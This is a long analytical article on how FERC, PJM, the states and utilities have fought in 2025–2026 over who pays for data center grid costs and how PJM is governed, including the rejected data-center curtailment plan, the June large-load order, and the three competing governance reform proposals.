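The companies' record in state cases gives a better idea of what they will accept. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition supported the settlement that produced Indiana's rate. In Ohio they opposed AEP Ohio's plan and backed an alternative with lighter terms. Indiana's rate applies to any very large user, while Ohio's applies only to data centers, which the industry considers unfair. The complaint has some basis, because a steel mill and a data center with the same demand need the same power lines, but developers are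 proposing many more data centers than steel mills.

Utilities generally want long commitments from data centers, but they also want the business. They earn a return on the lines they build, and growth lets them spread existing costs over more sales. The backstop plan that Exelon, Dominion and PPL supported with the Data Center Coalition in June would have kept most decisions about data centers with utilities and their state regulators.

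Governors want data center investment without higher bills for voters. In February 2026, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro announced standards under which data center developers that bring or pay for their own power can get faster permits and other state support. The state clearly has the power to do this, but the standards reach only developers who want its help.

State regulators have been more concerned about keeping their authority. In response to DOE's 2025 proposal, their national association, NARUC, told FERC that connecting retail customers to the grid is a matter for the states.

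DOE has since argued in a filing that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or get canceled can help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). PJM can do the tracking under federal rules, and states can use the results to set rates. This is probably the most practical division of labor on offer, since neither side has to give up authority.

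### The plan to cut off data centers first

PJM also tried to protect other customers by deciding who would lose power first in a shortage. Its board announced the plan in July, together with the backstop auction (Howland, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*, 2026). New data centers of 50 MW or more would have had to bring their own generation to avoid having their power cut first, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*.

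Under the plan, a developer could either connect a data center with matching new capacity and get ordinary service, or connect it without that capacity on an interim basis and accept having its power cut before other customers'. PJM would not have had to refuse anyone a connection. The market monitor had sought such refusals in a complaint that FERC denied in March for lack of proof (NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026)).

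On 9 October FERC rejected both the interim service and the rules on bringing new capacity. The commissioners wrote that federal law "leaves to the states alone" the regulation of retail sales, according to an extract from The Hill in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). That phrase comes from the Supreme Court's 2016 decision, in which the Court ruled for FERC but carefully limited the ruling.

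The 2016 case also helps explain why the plan was vulnerable. The customers in that case volunteered to cut their consumption for money, and states could keep them out of the program. Under PJM's plan, a data center without new supply would have had no other way to connect, and PJM would in effect have set the terms on which a retail customer received electricity.

Howland reported that FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory. If two data centers put the same strain on the grid, PJM would cut power first to the one that hadn't signed a contract for a new power plant. PJM had a sensible reason for this, since the other data center had added to the region's supply. But among data centers that hadn't added supply, PJM would also have cut power to new ones before old ones.

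Marcellus Drilling News reported that FERC kept "two small pieces" of the plan. These appear to be the common definition of a large load and the registry, which FERC accepted in the same order. *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026) described a big change in how PJM tracks huge new users. The definition and registry are useful for forecasting, but neither gives a data center a reason to bring a power plant.

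States could adopt the rejected policy themselves. In an emergency, PJM tells utilities how much demand to cut, and the utilities choose which customers lose power. A state can regulate that choice. Texas, where most of the grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction, passed a law in 2025 that makes new users of 75 MW or more subject to power cuts during emergencies. Achieving the same result across PJM's region would require similar action by 13 states and Washington, D.C. A state that did nothing would still benefit when data centers in neighboring states shut down.

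### What FERC can require on the transmission side

FERC has more power over how data centers use the high-voltage grid. It first used that power on data centers next to power plants. A data center that uses 600 MW beside a 500 MW plant might ask PJM to count only the 100 MW difference as its demand on the grid. According to the law firm Blank Rome (2025), FERC found in December 2025 that such netting creates reliability problems for large loads and that PJM's tariff did not adequately protect other customers from the resulting costs.

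FERC told PJM to offer such data centers new types of transmission service. One lets them connect sooner if they accept interruptions until the necessary grid upgrades are finished, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. These interruptions are due to a shortage of transmission lines, which is a federal matter. The similar interim service that FERC rejected in October addressed a shortage of power plants, which is much closer to what states regulate.

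The hardest legal question is who has jurisdiction over connecting the data center itself. FERC still declined to settle it, but did claim authority over the power plant's connection and over transmission service for the data center (Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026)).

It also left open the possibility that a data center getting nearly all its power from the plant next door would pay little or nothing for the grid, even if it relies on the grid to keep its supply stable. In June 2026 FERC decided that it did not have enough evidence to impose a minimum charge. Commissioner Judy Chang accepted this in a concurrence, but warned that costs could shift to other customers if many data centers took little grid service. PJM must now report every year on how data centers use the new services and what they pay.

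### The June order and PJM's answer

On 18 June 2026 FERC turned to large loads that are not beside a power plant. In FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the commissioners found that PJM's tariff appeared to be unjust and unreasonable because it lacked rules for serving these customers. They gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days to defend the tariff or explain how they would fix it. The order covers four subjects:

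- how utilities and suppliers apply for transmission service for a large load, how PJM studies the request, and what rules apply once the load is running
- what grid upgrades cost, and an agreement to recover that cost
- service for large loads that are willing to limit their use of the grid
- terms for power plants that serve a large load nearby

FERC suggested a threshold of 50 MW, compared with 20 MW in DOE's proposal. Its order focuses on the companies that take transmission service "on behalf of" large loads, usually utilities or other suppliers, rather than on the data centers themselves. This puts FERC in a stronger legal position, because it has authority over transmission service even when the power goes to a retail customer.

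The cost recovery agreement comes closest to making data centers pay. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on upgrades for a data center that opens late, and ordinary transmission charges bring in only $60 million. An agreement could require the data center's supplier to pay the other $40 million. FERC wants such payments credited against what transmission owners collect from everyone, so other customers' bills would fall. But the supplier would still need a contract or a state rate to recover the money from the data center.

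Consumer advocates from five states said the order did too little because it failed to address how PJM divides the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Their point is strong. An agreement can ensure that a data center pays what it owes, but it gives other customers limited protection if PJM's ordinary rules assign them most of the cost of a new line.

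The June orders, which also covered other grid operators, did not give the administration all it wanted either, but they kept the operators on a "short leash", according to Sorg and Paullin (2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, and called this "not a threat" but "a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

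PJM responded on 16 November, three months after the original deadline. It proposed to study new large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Four other grid operators also responded, with plans that differed considerably from PJM's (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*).

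Studying a power plant and a data center together can reveal savings that separate studies miss. If a 500 MW plant and a 500 MW data center are to connect two substations apart, separate studies have to plan for carrying the plant's power to distant customers and for bringing power in to the data center. A joint study may show that the two need little more than the lines between them. The benefit would be smaller for a data center in northern Virginia whose new supply is in Illinois, since PJM would still need enough transmission across the region.

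One year would be much shorter than the waits of more than eight years for projects that opened in 2025, but it is more than twice the 150 days that the White House and the governors had requested for power plant studies.

Under the June order, others have 30 days to comment on PJM's response, until about 16 December. FERC has no fixed deadline for deciding a section 206 case. It has said that any new rules should leave time to complete connection agreements that are nearly final, so some of the data centers behind the current shortage could connect under the old rules.

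## Can FERC change how PJM is governed?

FERC can probably let PJM change some rules without its members' approval, but it has much less power over how the members choose PJM's board. It also can't make utilities share their filing rights with the states. In July 2026 Chairman Swett told PJM and its members to agree on reforms by the end of September, or FERC would impose its own. The members approved only the version they wrote themselves, which the states and governors rejected. FERC does not appear to have imposed any reforms by early November.

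### How a late auction became a dispute about PJM

PJM's board could propose a backstop without its members' approval, but it took more than six months to file one and moved the auction date twice. Critics concluded that the board was reluctant to use this power and blamed the members, who elect the board.

In 2025 PJM's members voted out two managers, including the chair, Mark Takahashi, according to Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton's *FERC warns PJM's power market players against inaction* (2026). FERC Commissioner David LaCerte said that "players should not be able to fire the referees". Utility Dive reported that he also described a "cultural quagmire" in which managers were too afraid of losing their seats to use their authority or work with the states.

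PJM denied that its board was unwilling to act. In comments to FERC that August, PJM (2026) listed a dozen section 205 filings since 2022 in which the board had acted independently. Five of them came between December 2024 and February 2025, a few months before the members removed the two managers. That timing would give any manager a reason to be careful, though it doesn't prove that the members were punishing the board.

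The members' veto over energy market and transmission planning rules did not cause the backstop's delay, because PJM already had the right to file the backstop. Some speakers at FERC's July conference called filing rights a "red herring" for this reason (Phillips, Gulstone et al., *FERC Holds Conference to Consider Major PJM Governance Reforms*, 2026). If the board was too timid, changing how its managers keep their seats would help more than giving PJM new powers.

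### The conference and the deadline

FERC held the conference on 23 July 2026, in docket AD26-7, nine days after PJM announced its second capacity shortfall. Swett had already said that the auction results compounded existing "alarm bells" (Howland 2026, *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’*). At the conference, Swett said PJM faced a "grave legitimacy crisis". Some transmission owners were openly discussing leaving, and companies in PJM's markets had lost confidence in its ability to make decisions.

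Swett then set the deadline at the end of September. LaCerte promised to use "every single legal authority within us, and maybe some more".

The administration supported them. Peter Lake of the National Energy Dominance Council, the White House body behind the Statement of Principles, said the White House "will not tolerate continued failure". He pointed to MISO and the Texas grid operator, where members have a "voice but not a veto". Deputy Energy Secretary James Danly questioned the independence of a board "chosen by the people that are going to be overseen by it".

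The companies agreed more than one might have expected. The utility American Electric Power (AEP) favored making members' votes advisory, expanding PJM's filing rights and giving states a larger role. PSEG, a New Jersey utility, was open to advisory votes but preferred other reforms.

PJM's market monitor, headed by Joseph Bowring, warned that "speed to a bad decision is not the solution", according to Phillips and colleagues. It wanted to change how PJM nominates managers and to prevent members from voting them out without hearing from the states.

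After the conference, FERC asked 20 questions about possible reforms. PJM surveyed its voting members in early August, but only 52 companies answered, about a tenth of those eligible, and many chose "maybe". Swett had warned at the conference that FERC would assume silent stakeholders did not care.

On 10 August FERC issued a notice starting a mediation process and directed PJM to prepare a first set of reforms. Confidential talks with FERC's mediators began on 1 September, and PJM planned to put a reform package to its members on 24 September, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Outlines Governance Reforms* (2026). Altenburg recalls that from 2009 to 2011 PJM and its members also discussed redistributing filing rights but did not reach an agreement.

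### The three proposals

PJM's management published eight points in August:

1. PJM could file changes to the energy market, reserve markets and transmission planning without the members' approval. To allow this, PJM would keep those rules only in its tariff and remove them from the Operating Agreement.
2. Members' votes would become advisory. PJM would add two faster forms of consultation, one that the chief executive could start and one conducted almost entirely in writing.
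3. PJM would abolish the Markets and Reliability Committee, whose work it considers a duplicate of the Members Committee's.
4. Managers would serve a single nine-year term instead of renewable three-year terms.
5. The board would explore holding open sessions on major independent decisions, in which each manager could explain a vote.
6. PJM would send FERC certain state proposals on resource adequacy, meaning whether the region has enough power plants and other capacity.
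7. Governors' offices would join the utility commissions in OPSI, the organization that represents the states at PJM.
8. The states would appoint members of the board's Nominating Committee.

The sixth point came with many conditions. PJM and its members would already have to be working on the issue, and the states would have to sign an agreement on who is responsible for what. A supermajority of OPSI and a majority of the Members Committee would then have to support the proposal. Even then, PJM's board could refuse to file it if it thought the proposal would endanger reliability.

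PJM revised its plan on 23 September, during the mediation. The advocacy newsletter Power Play NJ (2026), in *Corporate PJM members shoot down consumer advocate proposal to reform grid operator*, compared the revision with the members' version:

| Subject | PJM's management | The members |
|---|---|---|
| Members' votes | Advisory (August plan) | Binding, with sector voting extended to lower committees |
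| State proposals on resource adequacy | Support from at least eight states with 66% of the region's demand; the board could object only on reliability grounds | Two-thirds support from the members |
| Nominating Committee | Two state seats and another independent appointee | One state seat |
| Managers' terms | Nine years in August, then four renewable years in September | Four renewable years |

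The region's consumer advocates proposed a third plan, which went further than PJM's by giving nobody a veto over the states' proposals. Jameson Tweedie, Delaware's ratepayer advocate, presented it with the head of the advocates' regional association. At the July conference, Tweedie had called for PJM's governing documents to commit it clearly to the public interest, a change PJM later said it supported.

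The five sectors now have five of the Nominating Committee's seven votes. Adding one state representative and keeping the other seats the same would leave the sectors with a majority, five votes out of eight. PJM's September plan would give them five out of ten, so they would need at least one more vote to choose a candidate. But the full membership would still elect the managers and could reject candidates the states liked.

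PJM weakened its plan most on board terms. Members can replace most of the nine managers in two annual elections under three-year terms, but would need five elections under nine-year terms with one seat up each year. A manager who could not serve again would also not have to worry about reelection. Under the September versions, managers would still need the members' support to keep their seats after four years.

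One useful change in the members' version is weighting votes by sector in the lower committees, which would reduce the advantage that large power producers get from their affiliates' votes. In August, ODEC (2026), an electric cooperative, had proposed sector voting in those committees and an end to affiliate voting. ODEC also wanted states to have a role in nominations, but no formal votes or filing rights.

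However, a two-thirds requirement in the lower committees would also let two sectors block a proposal there, and they could stop a state proposal from reaching FERC. Generation and transmission owners have often voted together against changes that might lower capacity costs, so a governor's proposal to lower them would probably fail.

### The vote on 30 September

The Members Committee considered all three plans at a special meeting on the day of Swett's deadline and approved only the members' version. PJM reported the result to FERC the same day and added that OPSI, the PJM Governors' Collaborative and other state representatives did not consider it satisfactory.

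In a letter to PJM's board, state officials accused its members of trying to "retain and even expand power for themselves". The officials objected to new filing rights for members over resource adequacy, a steering committee that members would control, and the members' veto over state proposals. Danielle Friel Otten, a Pennsylvania legislator speaking for a group of lawmakers from PJM's states, said members were "voting themselves veto power over the very decisions at issue".

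The objection to the new filing rights is strong, because they would give members power over capacity rules, which the board can now file alone. Giving members that power is hard to reconcile with Swett's demand for a more decisive PJM.

The members have a reasonable case for keeping some control. They pay for PJM's mistakes, and many know its markets better than state officials do. A group of states could also propose a rule that lowered its own bills at other states' expense. But advisory votes would still let members explain these problems to the board and to FERC.

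### How far FERC's power extends

FERC can reject a proposal to put the members' plan into PJM's governing documents. It is harder for FERC to impose a different plan, because two D.C. Circuit rulings limit what it can order.

In *Atlantic City Electric Co. v. FERC* (2002), the court held that FERC could not make PJM's utilities give up their right to propose changes to their own rates.

*California Independent System Operator Corp. v. FERC* (2004) concerned the board of California's grid operator. FERC thought the board, appointed by the governor, was not independent enough. It ordered the grid operator to replace the board using a selection process FERC had designed. FERC argued that choosing a board was a "practice" affecting rates, which section 206 would allow it to correct.

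The court disagreed and limited section 206 to practices that affect rates directly. A board's decisions influence rates, but so do many other things inside a company. The court said FERC could instead refuse to recognize the organization as an independent grid operator.

Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, thinks FERC still has enough power to reform PJM. In *FERC has options for modernizing PJM's governance*, Peskoe (2026) argues that FERC's jurisdiction over transmission governance lets it change both the division of filing rights and the Nominating Committee.

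The argument about filing rights fits the cases well. In *Atlantic City*, FERC was taking rights away from utilities, whereas removing the members' veto over energy market filings would give PJM, which is itself a utility under the law, more freedom to file. FERC would have to preserve the transmission owners' separate right to propose their own rates.

*California ISO* is also less of an obstacle here, because rules about who can change PJM's prices are more closely related to rates than rules about who sits on its board. In 2014 the same court allowed FERC to require utilities to take part in regional transmission planning, because it considered planning a practice that directly affects rates.

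FERC would still need evidence that the members' veto is unlawful. In December 2024 it found that PJM had not proved this for transmission planning. The two failed capacity auctions would not help much, since members have no veto over capacity filings. PJM's long effort to reform its reserve markets would be better evidence. Members could reply that they approve most issues that reach a vote in the senior committees.

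Transmission owners also tried to give PJM control of planning through an agreement, but FERC rejected it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rejection in June 2026 because of a problem with one amendment, according to *DC Circ. Backs FERC Rejection Of Grid-Planning Deal* (Dreid, 2026). The decision therefore did not establish that members must keep their veto.

Peskoe's claim about the Nominating Committee is riskier, because the court in the California case rejected FERC's control over the method of choosing a board as well as its order to replace the members, and a new Nominating Committee is a new method. PJM's case might be different because FERC would not be replacing the whole board and has accepted the agreement that contains PJM's selection rules. PJM itself, however, told FERC that precedent suggests the Members Committee should approve any state seats.

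FERC could threaten to withdraw its recognition of PJM as a regional grid operator, but the threat would be weak in practice because 67 million people would still need someone to run the grid the next day. FERC therefore has the least clear authority to order the reforms that the market monitor considers most important.

Kent Chandler, a former Kentucky utility regulator now at the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in testimony published by the institute that PJM's board could voluntarily share its filing rights over resource adequacy with the states. He said utilities could also choose to give states a formal role in proposing how to divide transmission costs.

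### The states' request for a right to file

The states want to be able to submit their own proposals to FERC under section 205, instead of having to bring complaints under section 206. OPSI (2026) asked for a "level playing field" with PJM and the transmission owners. It also asked that PJM's tariff recognize the Governors' Collaborative and give it a way to raise issues even if members object.

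Before the January proposal, Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman, had already called for states to get filing rights over how PJM divides costs, similar to the rights states have in MISO. Bacon's Rebellion reproduced his statement in *PJM Technical Conference* (2025).

The governors prefer an arrangement known in the industry as a "jump ball", in which FERC would receive proposals from both PJM and state regulators if they disagreed on a major issue. The governors based their plan on ISO New England, the grid operator for six northeastern states, according to Latitude Media.

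In New England, though, market participants hold the jump ball right. If their committee supports an alternative market rule with at least 60% of its vote, ISO New England must file that version alongside its own. FERC can adopt either one or combine parts of both without first finding the existing rule unlawful. The New England states have a separate committee that gives its views on board candidates and policy filings. The governors of PJM's states want to combine the jump ball and the states' committee, with the states controlling the alternative proposal.

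This would remove much of the advantage PJM gets from writing a filing. For instance, if the states had sent FERC a lower price cap in a jump ball when PJM extended the collar, FERC could have chosen whichever cap it preferred.

Joseph Kelliher, another former FERC chairman, argues that the Federal Power Act doesn't allow this because Section 205 is for utilities, and state commissions are not utilities. He relies mainly on *Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities v. FERC* (1984), an opinion by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice.

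In that case, Massachusetts had ordered a utility to ask FERC for a change in how the utility set rates. The utility filed the request, but FERC rejected it because section 205 covers changes that a utility proposes, "not those that a state regulator requires it to propose". The court agreed. Otherwise, a state could change a wholesale rate without first proving the existing rate unlawful, which even FERC cannot do.

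The case is a serious problem for OPSI's plan, which would require PJM and the transmission owners to file what the states want. If FERC imposed that requirement over their objections, *Atlantic City* would be a second obstacle.

Whether PJM can agree to such an arrangement is less clear. The Massachusetts utility was following an order, whereas PJM's board would be consenting in advance. The *Atlantic City* court also wrote that utilities may voluntarily give up "some of their rate-filing freedom" by contract. Kelliher thinks that the judges meant contracts that fix a price for a time, and that FERC should reject state proposals even if PJM agrees to file them.

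Kelliher's reading is plausible, but it would threaten rights that PJM's members already have. According to PJM's comments, the Members Committee can vote to file changes to the Operating Agreement that PJM has not filed. The committee includes traders, factories and consumer advocates and, like a state commission, is not a utility. Members could answer that the Operating Agreement is their own contract, but that argument would not apply to the new filing rights over resource adequacy that they approved for themselves in September.

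FERC has accepted state filing arrangements in other regions for more than 20 years. Kelliher voted for the first, in the Southwest Power Pool in 2004, and now calls it one of the votes he most regrets. To his knowledge, no court has reviewed any of these arrangements, and a complaint at FERC seeks to have them removed. If FERC accepted a filing right for PJM's states, a court could therefore still overturn it.

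### What could happen without an order

PJM sent FERC the September vote as an informational update, not as proposed changes to its rules, so FERC had nothing to accept or reject. Several reforms could still go ahead if the right group agreed:

| Reform | Who could agree to it | If FERC had to order it |
|---|---|---|
| PJM files energy market and planning changes without a members' vote | The members | Possible, with proof that the present rule is unlawful |
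| States join the Nominating Committee, or managers serve longer terms | The members | Doubtful after *California ISO* |
| PJM files state proposals on resource adequacy | PJM's board | Doubtful after *Atlantic City* and the Massachusetts case |
| Transmission owners file state proposals on dividing transmission costs | The transmission owners | Doubtful for the same reasons |

The board has the most room to act on the third reform. It could offer to send the states' proposals to FERC even though the members rejected PJM's plan. This would be a good test of the independence the board told FERC it had, but it would also annoy the members, who decide whether the board's managers get another term.

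On 8 October, the 13 governors and the mayor of Washington, D.C., formally established the Governors' Collaborative at a summit in Chicago, according to *Governors unite to demand accountability from power grid operator PJM* (Knapp, 2026). The governors had been working together for some time, but the agreement gives them a permanent organization for seeking changes at PJM.

FERC has been slower to follow up. On 2 November, more than a month after the deadline, the consumer group Consumers for Better Grid was still urging it to reject the members' plan and require formal roles for states, in *Federal Energy Regulators Must Stand by Promises to Reform PJM* (2026). FERC may be looking for a legal basis that would survive an appeal. If it opens a section 206 case, it will have no fixed deadline, and PJM will keep its present governance in the meantime.

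### Threats to leave PJM

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro has threatened to take the state out of PJM, and AEP said earlier in 2026 that it was considering leaving. By the July conference, neither had done more than threaten to leave. Shapiro's participation in the Governors' Collaborative suggests that Pennsylvania still hopes to change PJM from within.

A state cannot simply resign from PJM, because PJM's members are companies and public bodies such as consumer advocates' offices. Pennsylvania would have to get its utilities to withdraw their transmission lines and then find someone else to run the grid and arrange enough capacity. Private power plants in the state could still try to sell their output to PJM. Ohio law requires utilities that own transmission lines to belong to a regional organization, so to leave PJM, AEP's Ohio utility would need to join another one or get the law changed.

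FERC has limited power to keep a utility in PJM. It once claimed that leaving was a transfer of utility property that required its approval, but a court rejected that claim in *Atlantic City*. FERC can still review the new rates and tariffs that a departure would require.

AEP's threat to leave gives PJM a reason to adopt the changes AEP wants, including a larger role for states. But companies that dislike those changes can also threaten to leave, and some speakers at the conference said such threats had helped block reform. FERC therefore has to consider whether an order strong enough to satisfy the governors would drive out some of the utilities whose lines make up PJM's grid.
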